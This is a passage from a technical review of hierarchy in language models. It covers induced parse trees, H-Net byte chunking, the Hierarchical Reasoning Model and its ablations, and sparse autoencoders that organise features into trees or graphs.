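Training with trees also requires a parser. Parsers such as Benepar learn from sentences that linguists have annotated by hand, so a model that needs less text because of its trees still relies on this labour. Wang and colleagues also had to parse the questions and answers in their tests. They worked only on English and did not measure how parser errors affected the models. Their parser learned from news, so it may make more mistakes on general web pages, which would put the trees at a disadvantage in the billion-parameter experiment.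 Parsers are worse for the many languages that have few annotated sentences.

### Models that find their own trees

A model that induces parse trees itself doesn't need a parser. Arps and colleagues compared three such models. StructFormer and UDGN predict which words depend on which and use these predictions to restrict attention. GPST builds a binary tree with a neural version of the inside-outside algorithm, then generates the sentence and the tree together. Arps and colleagues trained each model three times on about 100 million tokens of English, changing only the random seed.

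Different runs of the same model produced different trees. In one run of StructFormer, the predicted parent of a word was the previous word 48% of the time and the next word 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 51% in another run. In GPST's three runs, the trees scored 16, 30 and 40 out of 100 for overlap with purely left-branching trees. The trees changed little late in training, so each run had largely converged on its own trees.

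GPST's trees matched a parser's moderately well, with an overlap of around 40 out of 100. For StructFormer and UDGN, the match was at most 26%. A tree that differs from a parser's is not necessarily wrong. But if the same model finds a different tree on each run, its trees are a poor basis for explaining how it works, and at most one run can have found the structure that linguists describe.

The induced trees also did not improve overall grammar scores in English. An ordinary transformer scored 76.3 on BLiMP, ahead of StructFormer (73.5), GPST (72.4) and UDGN (69.8). GPST did slightly better than the transformer on binding and on subject–verb agreement (87.6 against 85.6). The comparison with GPST does not isolate the effect of the trees, because the transformer learned to fill in masked words while GPST learned to generate text from left to right. GPST also took almost three times as long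 to train for the same number of steps.

Arps and colleagues also trained the models on artificial languages of matched brackets, whose correct trees are known. GPST did best on sequences longer than those in training, and its accuracy fell least when the two brackets of a pair were far apart. With 64 kinds of bracket, its trees contained about 88% of the correct phrases. StructFormer scored close to 100% on sequences of familiar length without finding the correct trees. It assigned nearly equal probability to each bracket's possible parents, so its tree hardly restricted attention.

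## Architectures with built-in levels

Designers can also build levels into a model without using trees, and let training determine what each level represents. H-Net (2025) groups the bytes of a text into chunks and can group those chunks into longer ones. Adding this second level of chunks improved its predictions for the same compute, although the longer chunks averaged only about one word. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 2025) solves puzzles with two modules that update at different rates. HRM learned difficult puzzles from about a thousand examples, but it kept most of its advantage on one benchmark when other researchers removed the two-level design.

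### From bytes to chunks and back

Ordinary language models already have one hand-designed level, the tokenizer, a fixed program that groups characters into tokens. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) replaces it with a grouping that the model learns. The paper's model, H-Net, reads raw bytes. In English, each letter, space or punctuation mark is one byte.

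A small encoder first computes a vector for every byte. A routing module then compares each vector with the one before it:

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned linear transformations of the two vectors. A new chunk starts at byte $t$ if $p_t$ is at least 0.5, which happens when the angle between the transformed vectors is at least 90 degrees.

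For example, "new product!" has 12 bytes. The first byte always starts a chunk. If the cosine is −1 at the space and at the exclamation mark, and positive everywhere else, the chunks are "new", " product" and "!". H-Net keeps only the vector of each chunk's first byte, so the main network, which contains most of the parameters, processes 3 vectors instead of 12. The vector at the space can represent "new" because the encoder has read those letters by then.

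The main network computes an output from that vector, and H-Net copies this output to all eight positions from the space to the "t". A small decoder combines it with the encoder's vector for each byte and predicts "product!" one byte at a time. The main network therefore has to predict the word before the decoder spells it out.

Starting a chunk is an all-or-nothing choice, which gives gradient descent nothing to adjust gradually. H-Net therefore blends the main network's output $\hat z_j$ for chunk $j$ with the result for the previous chunk:

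$$\bar z_j = P_j\,\hat z_j + (1 - P_j)\,\bar z_{j-1}$$

where $P_j$ is the value of $p_t$ at the start of the chunk. If another chunk started at the "d" of "product" with a value of 0.6, the decoder would receive 60% of the new output and 40% of the previous one. Without this blending, the average chunk length fluctuated severely during training and predictions became much worse. An extra term in the loss keeps the average length near a target, because the model could otherwise keep almost every byte or discard too many.

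The main network can itself be an H-Net. It then groups the chunks again, which adds a second level.

### One level against two

Hwang and colleagues compared H-Nets with a transformer that uses a tokenizer. All models trained on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text and used about the same compute per byte. The table gives results at two compute budgets, matched to transformers with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better. The task score is the average accuracy on seven tests.

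| Model | Bits per byte, 760M budget | Tasks, 760M budget | Bits per byte, 1.3B budget | Tasks, 1.3B budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with tokenizer | 0.756 | 53.3 | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| H-Net, fixed chunks of six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6 | not tested | not tested |
| H-Net, chunks split at spaces | 0.755 | 53.4 | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| H-Net, one learned level | 0.755 | 53.6 | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two learned levels | 0.743 | 55.5 | 0.715 | 58.2 |

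One learned level did about as well as splitting the text at spaces. Adding a second level clearly improved the results, and the smaller two-level H-Net matched the larger transformer on the seven tasks.

The two-level model also has more parameters than the model with one learned level (870 million against 680 million at the smaller budget). Its main network processes fewer vectors, so it can be larger for the same compute. But size alone doesn't explain the gain, because the model that splits at spaces has 850 million parameters and predicted no better than the 680-million-parameter model.

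The type of layer is harder to rule out as a cause of the two-level model's gain. H-Net's encoders and decoders consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state instead of storing every position. The second level adds more of these layers. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing some of the main network's transformer layers with Mamba-2 layers also improved the two-level model. Comparing the two-level model with a one-level H-Net that has the same mixture of layers would show how much of the gain comes from the second level.

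Korchinski and colleagues argue that explicit stacking is largely redundant in models that predict their own hidden states. H-Net predicts bytes, so its results don't contradict that argument.

In other kinds of text, the advantage of learned chunks depended on whether spaces already mark useful units. On Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the two-level H-Net reached 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.748 for the version that splits at spaces and similar characters. On code, the two versions were almost equal, at 0.3161 and 0.3163.

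Hwang and colleagues claim their largest gain in sample efficiency on human DNA. Models without chunks needed about 3.6 times as much data as one-level H-Nets to reach the same perplexity. But the difference in final perplexity was small. Among the transformer versions, it was 2.705 with chunks and 2.769 without, while guessing uniformly among the four bases would give 4. When a model is improving slowly, a small difference in perplexity can correspond to a large ratio in the data needed.

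The DNA H-Nets also had about twice as many parameters as the models without chunks, although their compute should be similar if chunks average the intended three bases. None of the four models compared used fixed chunks of three bases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned boundaries mattered. It also doesn't test whether a second level helps.

### Do the chunks match words or phrases?

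In Hwang and colleagues' examples, the one-level H-Net starts most chunks at spaces. The first level of the two-level model also starts chunks at the first few letters of a word. The second level mostly produces whole words but sometimes joins several, as in "the backbone" and "such as".

Other examples look less tidy. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), which proposes a different way to set the chunk length, describes an H-Net that split "checking" into "ch" and "ecking" and spread "model" over three chunks. *H-Net++* (2025), which concerns languages with complex word forms, compares chunk boundaries with the boundaries between meaningful parts of words. The original H-Net had an F1 score of 68.4%, and a modified version reached 73.8%.

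H-Net learns boundaries that help it predict bytes, so a boundary inside a word is not necessarily a mistake. *SOMBRERO* (2026), which studies where these boundaries fall, explains that the model still predicts a chunk's first byte from the previous chunk, and the new chunk affects only the bytes after it. With a boundary at the "e" in "checking", the main network therefore runs again once the model has read "che". Hwang and colleagues note that the rest of a word is easy to predict after its first few letters, so extra computation at that point is useful even if "ch" means nothing.

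The chunks are also too short to contain most phrases. At the second level they average 7.0 bytes, compared with 6.0 when Hwang and colleagues split English text at spaces. "The owl that ate the mice" has 25 bytes, so it would typically span several chunks, and no level would represent it as one unit. H-Net's highest level therefore corresponds roughly to words, which are the lowest level of a parse tree. Hwang and colleagues suggest that further levels could represent clauses and sentences, but they did not try a third.

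### A slow module and a fast one

HRM's levels differ in how often they update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took the idea from the brain, where some regions change their activity more slowly than others. The model has 27 million parameters, divided between two small transformers. For a Sudoku, each transformer maintains its own state, with one vector per cell. If $x$ represents the clues, the fast module updates its state $z_L$ and the slow module updates its state $z_H$ as follows:

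$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H + z_L)$$

The fast module runs twice for each run of the slow one. After two such cycles, the model computes its answer from $z_H$. It can then refine the answer by starting another pass from the current states, for up to 16 passes. Training updates the weights after every pass, based on the error in that pass's answer.

Wang and colleagues intended HRM's slow module to plan and its fast module to work out the details. Recurrent networks often settle into a state that further computation changes little. Each update of the slow module is meant to prevent this by giving the fast module a new problem.

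HRM was trained separately on about 1,000 examples each of Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. In an ARC-AGI task, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM solved 55% of difficult Sudokus, 74.5% of the mazes and 40.3% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. A transformer of the same size that answered in a single pass scored 0%, 0% and 21%.

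The abstract claims nearly perfect performance on Sudoku and mazes from 1,000 training samples, but the near-perfect Sudoku results came from training on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles. The figure of 1,000 also excludes examples created by augmentation, such as swapping digits in a Sudoku or colours in an ARC-AGI grid. Augmentation gives the model its designers' knowledge that such changes leave the rules intact. The maze result is the cleanest evidence of sample efficiency, because Wang and colleagues did not augment the mazes.

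The HRM paper also reports a test for hierarchy inside the trained model. On Sudoku, the slow module's states varied over about 90 effective dimensions and the fast module's over about 30. In an untrained HRM, both figures were close to 41. The difference therefore comes from training, but it doesn't show that one module plans and the other carries out the plan. If the slow module's state, $z_H$, simply held the current answer, it would also have to vary widely, because different puzzles have different answers.

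### Removing the two levels

The single-pass transformer has neither HRM's two modules nor its repeated refinement, so comparing it with HRM cannot show which of them matters. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, describes an experiment that replaced both modules with one ordinary transformer of the same total size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer came within about five points of HRM. It might have come closer, since ARC Prize did not tune the transformer's settings and HRM used more compute.

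Refinement mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when it answered in a single pass.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives exact figures for ARC Prize's experiments. Replacing the two modules lowered the score from 39.0% to 35.7%, while training without repeated refinement lowered it to 19%. Removing only the hierarchy therefore lowered the score by about three points, whereas the original comparison had seemed to show that the hierarchy added about 19.

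Augmentation also contributed substantially, although 300 variants of each task worked almost as well as 1,000. HRM's training data includes example pairs from the same tasks it is tested on, though the test grids are new. When ARC Prize trained it on these tasks alone, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full set.

When HRM answers, it receives the new grid and an identification number, but not the task's example pairs. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number, so it cannot attempt a task that was missing from its training data. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that giving the model the example pairs had worked well on larger datasets, but identification numbers worked much better with the limited ARC data. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

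On tasks that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps hidden from developers, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The 32% was impressive for such a small model in 2025, but large models have since nearly solved ARC-AGI-1. In July 2026, the foundation reported a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### One network in place of two

Jolicoeur-Martineau then built the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with a single two-layer network. With at most 7 million parameters on these tests, it solved 87.4% of the Sudokus, 85.3% of the mazes, 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2. (The Sudoku figure comes from a version without attention, which solved none of the mazes. The version with attention solved 74.7% of the Sudokus.)

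The model still has two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau describes them as the current answer and the working notes behind it, not as a high and a low level. The network updates the notes six times, then uses them to update the answer. She changed one feature at a time and measured the share of Sudokus solved:

| Version | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4 |
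| Seven states instead of two | 77.6 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9 |
| Training through only the last two updates, as in HRM | 56.5 |
| HRM | 55.0 |

The largest difference comes from training. HRM's training adjusts the weights as if only the last two of the six updates in a pass had affected the answer. The Tiny Recursive Model's training accounts for all seven updates in the last cycle, and without this change the model performs barely better than HRM.

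Using separate networks made performance worse, so HRM's division into two modules was unnecessary in these experiments. But reducing the two states to one also made performance worse, and the successful version still updates one state more often than the other. The results are therefore clearer evidence against separate modules than against updating at two rates.

The smaller model answers an ARC-AGI task by solving many augmented versions of it and picking the most common answer. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) attributes a substantial part of the model's score to this procedure, so this score also can't be credited to the architecture alone. Two successors, *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), build on the smaller model rather than on HRM's two modules.

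### What HRM's two states do

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, independently tested HRM's hierarchy on Sudoku. They trained recurrent transformers with a single state, and one solved slightly more puzzles than the published HRM. Transformers that made only one pass did much worse. Rodrigues and Kang matched the training settings only broadly and did not retrain HRM, but their result agrees with ARC Prize's result on a different task.

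They also intervened on the two states and found that their roles depended on the task, which does not fit a fixed division between a planner and a worker. In Sudoku, $z_H$ held the developing solution, and preventing $z_L$ from changing had almost no effect. In mazes, $z_L$ held the developing path. Replacing it with the $z_L$ from another maze at any single step from the fifth of 16 onwards lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, whereas replacing $z_H$ had little effect until the last step.

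In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found other behaviour that is hard to reconcile with planning, and they compare it to guessing. HRM could fail on a puzzle with only one empty cell, and its answers often became correct suddenly, at one step, instead of improving steadily.

Rodrigues and Kang still see a benefit for interpretability, because researchers can intervene on each of the two states separately. But separating the states didn't reveal what each one was for, and neither did probing them. Probes detected violations of the Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy in both states, yet removing the directions the probes used affected the answers no more than removing random directions did.

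## Sparse autoencoders that arrange features in a tree

Researchers can also extract a hierarchy from a trained model's hidden states without changing the model. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes each hidden state with a few learned features. An ordinary SAE learns a flat list of features, and the general ones often have gaps, meaning they fail to activate on some inputs where a more specific feature does. Newer designs arrange the features in levels or trees, and some of them close most of these gaps. There is much less evidence that the language model itself uses these trees, or that they help people understand it.

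### A hidden state as a sum of features

An SAE is a small network trained on the hidden states $h$ of one layer of a language model. For each feature $i$ it learns a detector $e_i$, a threshold $a_i$ and a direction $d_i$. The detector determines how active the feature is, and the SAE rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions of the active features:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h - a_i), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

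Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to use few features for each token. Many recent SAEs replace this penalty with a limit on the number of active features, such as an average of 40 per token. Researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active to find out what it stands for.

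### Splitting and absorption

As the dictionary grows, general features tend to split into more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks may replace a single feature for punctuation marks. Each new feature is easy to understand, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation in general.

In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not respond to "Lily", because "Lily" had its own feature.

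A small calculation shows why training leads to this. Suppose that 100 tokens are female words and 10 of them are "Lily". The hidden state is $p$ for an ordinary female word and $p + c$ for "Lily", where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The SAE can represent these tokens perfectly in two ways:

- **Without a gap.** The female feature has direction $p$ and is active on all 100 tokens, and the "Lily" feature has direction $c$. The average number of active features is (90 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 1.1.
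- **With a gap.** The "Lily" feature has direction $p + c$, so it needs no help from the female feature, which is active only on the other 90 tokens. Every token uses one feature, for an average of 1.0.

Reconstruction is equally good with or without the gap, but the gap makes the features sparser, so training for sparsity favours it. A penalty on total activity also favours it. Scaled to length 1, the direction $p + c$ needs an activation of 1.41, so the average total activity is 1.04 with the gap and 1.1 without it. Under a fixed budget of active features, the SAE can use the freed feature for something else. The gap is also easy to learn, because a female detector with direction $p - c$ gives 1 for ordinary female words and 0 for "Lily".

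Anyone who relies on the female feature will therefore miss "Lily", even though the language model's hidden state for "Lily" still contains the direction $p$.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured both problems using the first letters of words. For splitting, they checked whether two features predict a letter much better than one, which was true for L but not for N. For absorption, they looked for tokens on which the features for a letter stay inactive and a more specific feature represents the letter instead. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. This benchmark is now standard, but its hierarchy is based on spelling, with "starts with L" above "Lily", so a good score does not guarantee a good taxonomy.

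### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues remove the incentive for gaps by training several dictionaries at once, each inside the next. They call the result a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls. The largest dictionary has 65,536 features, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 of these must also reconstruct the hidden state on their own:

$$\sum_{m} \Big\lVert h - b - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

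Suppose the smallest dictionary, made up of the first 2,048 features, includes the female feature but not the "Lily" feature. If the female feature is active on "Lily", this dictionary misses only $c$, a squared error of 1. If the female feature is inactive, the dictionary misses $p + c$, and the squared error doubles. Training therefore favors keeping general features active.

The test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a successor to Gemma-2B. With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a flat SAE of the same size. Each first letter needed one feature on average instead of three. But reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

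To measure interpretability, Bussmann and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a description of each feature and had it predict where the feature would be active. Its predictions were about as accurate for Matryoshka features as for flat ones. The large drop in absorption need not improve this score, because a feature like "female words except Lily" is also predictable if the description is good enough.

A Matryoshka SAE puts features in an order that tends to run from general to specific, but it doesn't record which feature is the parent of which, so researchers have to find those links afterwards. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful features in every run.

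### Extracting features one at a time

An ordinary SAE calculates all its activations at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead builds an SAE on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks features one by one. At each step it chooses the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with what remains of the hidden state, then subtracts that feature's contribution. The remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen. This suits a hierarchy in which a child feature adds a component perpendicular to its parent.

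One test used artificial data with 20 concepts, 11 at the top level and 9 below. When sibling concepts were not too similar, only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities within them. Flat SAEs mixed children with their parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative cosine similarities.

The negative cosines may follow from the nested loss. Suppose a parent $p$ always occurs with one of three equally common children, whose directions are perpendicular. A small dictionary with room for only one feature does best with $p$ plus the average of the children. The features for the children then represent their differences from this average. As with the ImageNet classes, these differences point away from one another, here with cosines of −0.5. So a hierarchical training objective can create geometry that someone might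 mistake for a property of the model.

On four vision models, with 25 times as many features as dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than the others for the same number of active features. But the algorithm isn't guaranteed to pick general features before specific ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, animal is (3, 0) and bird is (3, 4). If the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for animal and (0, 1) for what distinguishes birds, a bird's dot products with them are 3 and 4, so the algorithm picks the more specific feature first. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), the direction of bird itself, the dot product is 5 and one step completes the reconstruction. Absorption then occurs, because the animal feature stays inactive for birds.

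Later results on a language model fit this analysis. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction, but it had more splitting and absorption than a flat SAE, and an automated judge rated its features less interpretable. Costa and colleagues had presented the design as a tool for studying one kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general.

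### A small dictionary behind each parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, wrote the links into the SAE itself. Their H-SAE has two levels. Each top-level feature has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 children, which the SAE consults only when the parent is active:

$$\hat h = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } 32} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j h) \Big)$$

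Here $z_j$ is the activation of parent $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the hidden state to four or eight dimensions, the small SAE activates one child in that space, and $U_j$ maps the result back to the original space. A corgi is thus represented as dog plus a correction for corgi, following the right angles that Park and colleagues reported in Gemma.

If a parent feature fails to activate where it should, its children now can't activate there either, so the shortcut from the "Lily" example no longer works within a family. Absorption can still occur if a feature from another family covers "Lily".

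Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs of several sizes, including one with about 16,000 parents and 16 children for each. The training data was a billion hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, computed on Wikipedia text in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the hidden states much better than flat SAEs with the same number of top-level features, with little extra computation. They also had less absorption, and absorption increased more slowly with dictionary size. However, the H-SAEs could use up to 64 active features at once (32 parents with one child each), while the flat SAE used 32. A flat SAE with 64 active features would be a fairer comparison for reconstruction.

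Another test compared the same sentences in different languages. An English sentence and its French translation shared, on average, 3.8 of their eight most active features on the last token in the H-SAE, and 3.1 in the flat SAE. The other five language pairs also shared more features in the H-SAE.

Muchane and colleagues judged interpretability mostly by reading the features. One parent feature is active on marriage words such as "nuptials", "betrothed" and the Hindi "shaadi". Its children include features for divorce, for engagements, and for marriages and honeymoons. This grouping looks sensible, but it isn't a taxonomy, because a divorce is not a kind of marriage. The engagement feature also responds to a proposed "tie-up" between Oracle and another company. Another parent stands for the San Francisco Bay Area and has a child for Stanford, which is part of the area. The gate requires only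 that a child is never active without its parent, so the child can be a kind, a part or a subtopic of what the parent represents.

### False parents

Even that requirement can produce links between unrelated features. Researchers often take one feature to be the parent of another if it is active in nearly all cases where the other is. Cao and colleagues found two ways this goes wrong. One feature had no clear meaning but was active on about 20% of all tokens, so it qualified as the parent of many others. Another feature stood for time, as in "today" and "weekdays", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it qualified as the parent of a political feature.

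They add a second condition, which is that both features must help to represent the child's concept. To test a pair, they train a probe to distinguish tokens with the child feature from all other tokens. The probe's direction $d^*$ stands for the concept, and the pair's score is the smaller of two dot products:

$$\min\left(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}}\right)$$

For the political feature, the parent's dot product is low, so the pair fails.

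The Tree SAE has two or four layers of features. As in H-SAE, a feature can be active only if its parent is, but the tree can be deeper than H-SAE's and features can change parents. Training moves inactive children to parents with a large share of the remaining error. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss includes the error in reconstructing the hidden state from each layer together with the layers above it.

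With 24,000 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE reconstructed hidden states better than both the flat and the Matryoshka SAE. Its absorption was about as low as the Matryoshka SAE's, and the automated judge rated the two about equally interpretable. One of the Tree SAE's trees separates company names from a more general feature, then divides them into finer groups. The Tree SAE also did much better than the others in the test for valid parent–child pairs, but Cao and colleagues designed it to meet the two conditions used in that test, so the result mainly shows that the training worked. Many of the Tree SAE's features were never active, and some of its pairs still failed the test.

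### A test with seven requirements

Each of these designs came with its own measure of success. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements and applies them to six kinds of SAE. In its running example, "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket" and "tennis serve".

- **Interpretability.** Each feature stands for a concept that people can understand.
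- **Abstractness.** The child is more specific than the parent.
- **Sibling similarity.** The children of one parent resemble one another.
- **Implication.** When "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis".
- **Dominance.** When both are active, "tennis" is usually at least as strong.
- **Refinement.** When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children usually is too.
- **Correlation.** When any of its children is active, "tennis" is stronger where they are stronger.

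Grandien and colleagues trained the SAEs on representations of images, so the results do not carry over directly to text. The representations came from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and from the multimodal model Gemma 4, which computes them for patches of an image. The researchers used 500,000 images to find the hierarchy and another 500,000 to evaluate it. H-SAE has its own parent–child links. For the other SAEs, the researchers linked features according to how often one was active when another was, then removed overly connected features and redundant links.

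The table shows the hierarchies found in CLIP, averaged over three training runs. "Nested sparsity" is a second Matryoshka design, in which the SAE must reconstruct the input with different numbers of active features. "Separate groups" divides the features into groups without nesting them.

| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Levels in the deepest branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 |
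| Separate groups | 974 | 168 | 2.7 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – |

The flat SAE already had reasonable families of features, in which children tended to be more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. But parents were often weaker than their children and often active when none of their children were. Both Matryoshka designs reduced these problems. With nested dictionaries, however, the children were no more reliably specific than chance would predict. Only nested sparsity produced many features below the second level, and even with it the clear difference in specificity was between the top two levels.

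H-SAE did worst on abstractness, with children that were almost never more specific than their parents. Its gate ensures that a child is never active without its parent but doesn't make the pair meaningful. The matching-pursuit SAE avoids activating similar features together, so the method found no hierarchy in it.

Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but its activation falls as the child's rises. None of the designs removed it, and a benchmark that only counts missing activations would not detect it.

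Grandien and colleagues count a feature as specific if the images that activate it are similar, so a feature with no consistent meaning looks abstract. H-SAE's poor score could therefore mean that its child features are too general or that they are just noise, and the researchers mention both possibilities. They also conclude from the stable totals in the table that the learned structure does not depend much on the training run. But two runs can produce equally large hierarchies without linking the same concepts.

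Two of the learned hierarchies show details that the scores don't capture. One puts various birds under a common feature and divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also includes angels, probably because of their wings. The other puts swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so this parent feature reflects an English word with two meanings, which WordNet would keep separate.

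### Graphs instead of trees

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, published in September 2026, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that giving each feature one parent distorts the structure. Their AG-SAE lets a feature have no parent, one parent or several, and compares whole sets of parents instead of adding links one at a time. A set $P$ qualifies for a child $c$ if its members are all active in most cases where the child is, and if their combined contribution resembles the child's:

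$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p\in P} z_p d_p \big\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c\rVert^2}$$

The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents do. The resulting graph guides further training of the SAE, and the two steps alternate until the graph and the SAE are both stable.

One test used artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered every feature's parents, while the Tree SAE found the correct parent for only two of the eight features with one parent. On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with 30,720 features, AG-SAE left 65% of the features without any links. Of the features with a parent, 24% had more than one, compared with fewer than 2% of noun synsets in WordNet.

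One feature, for "appellant" in descriptions of lawsuits, has three parents: appeals in court, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to a case. All three parents are active in 442 of the 484 cases where the child is, and the child is active in 442 of the 448 cases where all three parents are. The child is therefore almost exactly the overlap of its parents, which resembles a meet in Xiong's lattice. However, SAEs also merge concepts that often occur together, such as "red" and "triangle" into "red triangle", because this reduces the number of active features. A feature with several parents could be such a merger, made by the SAE and not by the language model.

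The formula also gives higher scores to children that duplicate their parents. In the "Lily" example, the solution without a gap gives the child the direction $c$, perpendicular to its parent $p$. With activations of 1, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, while an empty set of parents scores 0. AG-SAE would therefore assign no parent to this ideal child. Some of the 65% of features without links could be children like this.

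Shen and colleagues compared several designs on the same Gemma layer. A language model judged whether the descriptions of each parent and child fitted together, without being told which method had produced the pair. HSAE in the table is a 2026 tree design by Luo and colleagues, not the H-SAE described above. The last column covers children with a single parent.

| SAE | Variance explained | Absorption (%) | Interpretability of single features (%) | Pairs judged coherent (%) |
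|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 67.0 | 9.2 | 86.4 | 76.9 |
| Flat, links found afterwards | 66.8 | 51.4 | 80.0 | 69.1 |
| HSAE | 66.5 | 10.2 | 79.9 | 56.9 |
| Matryoshka, links found afterwards | 68.0 | 12.7 | 81.0 | 30.4 |
| Tree SAE | 66.3 | 5.1 | 75.1 | 23.3 |

Low absorption is a poor guide to whether a hierarchy makes sense. The Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the fewest coherent pairs, while the flat SAE had by far the most absorption and the second most coherent pairs. The Tree SAE also used about 41 active features per token, against 50 for the others, which affects the comparison.

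Shen and colleagues searched for the flat SAE's links among the same kinds of graph as AG-SAE's, but used a simpler similarity measure for the Matryoshka SAE. This may account for much of the difference between the flat and Matryoshka results, so the comparison does not show that flat features are better organised. The flat SAE's result does suggest that researchers can get a fairly coherent hierarchy without building one into the SAE.

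### Whether the language model uses the tree

A tree of features can be a good index for a reader even if the language model has no such tree. In H-SAE and the Tree SAE, the SAE's architecture imposes the rule that a child feature can be active only if its parent is. These designs would therefore still produce a tree if they were trained on the hidden states of an untrained transformer, and that tree would be a useful null baseline.

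There is good evidence that the features as a whole preserve information the language model uses. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced Gemma's hidden states with reconstructions, its predictions worsened by about the same amount with Matryoshka and flat SAEs, at least with many active features. They also removed features for one concept and checked that classifiers for other concepts still worked. The Matryoshka features were easier to remove separately. But these classifiers were applied to the SAE's features or reconstructions, so the test doesn't show what Gemma does with the features.

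Shen and colleagues tested how the features affect Gemma's output, using one feature for each first letter and 416 prompts. Removing AG-SAE's feature changed the target's logit, the score from which the model calculates its probability, by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for the flat SAE. Adding the feature changed it by 4.79, compared with 4.22. Random directions of the same size changed it by at most 0.14. The features therefore influence the output, and training with the graph increased their effect.

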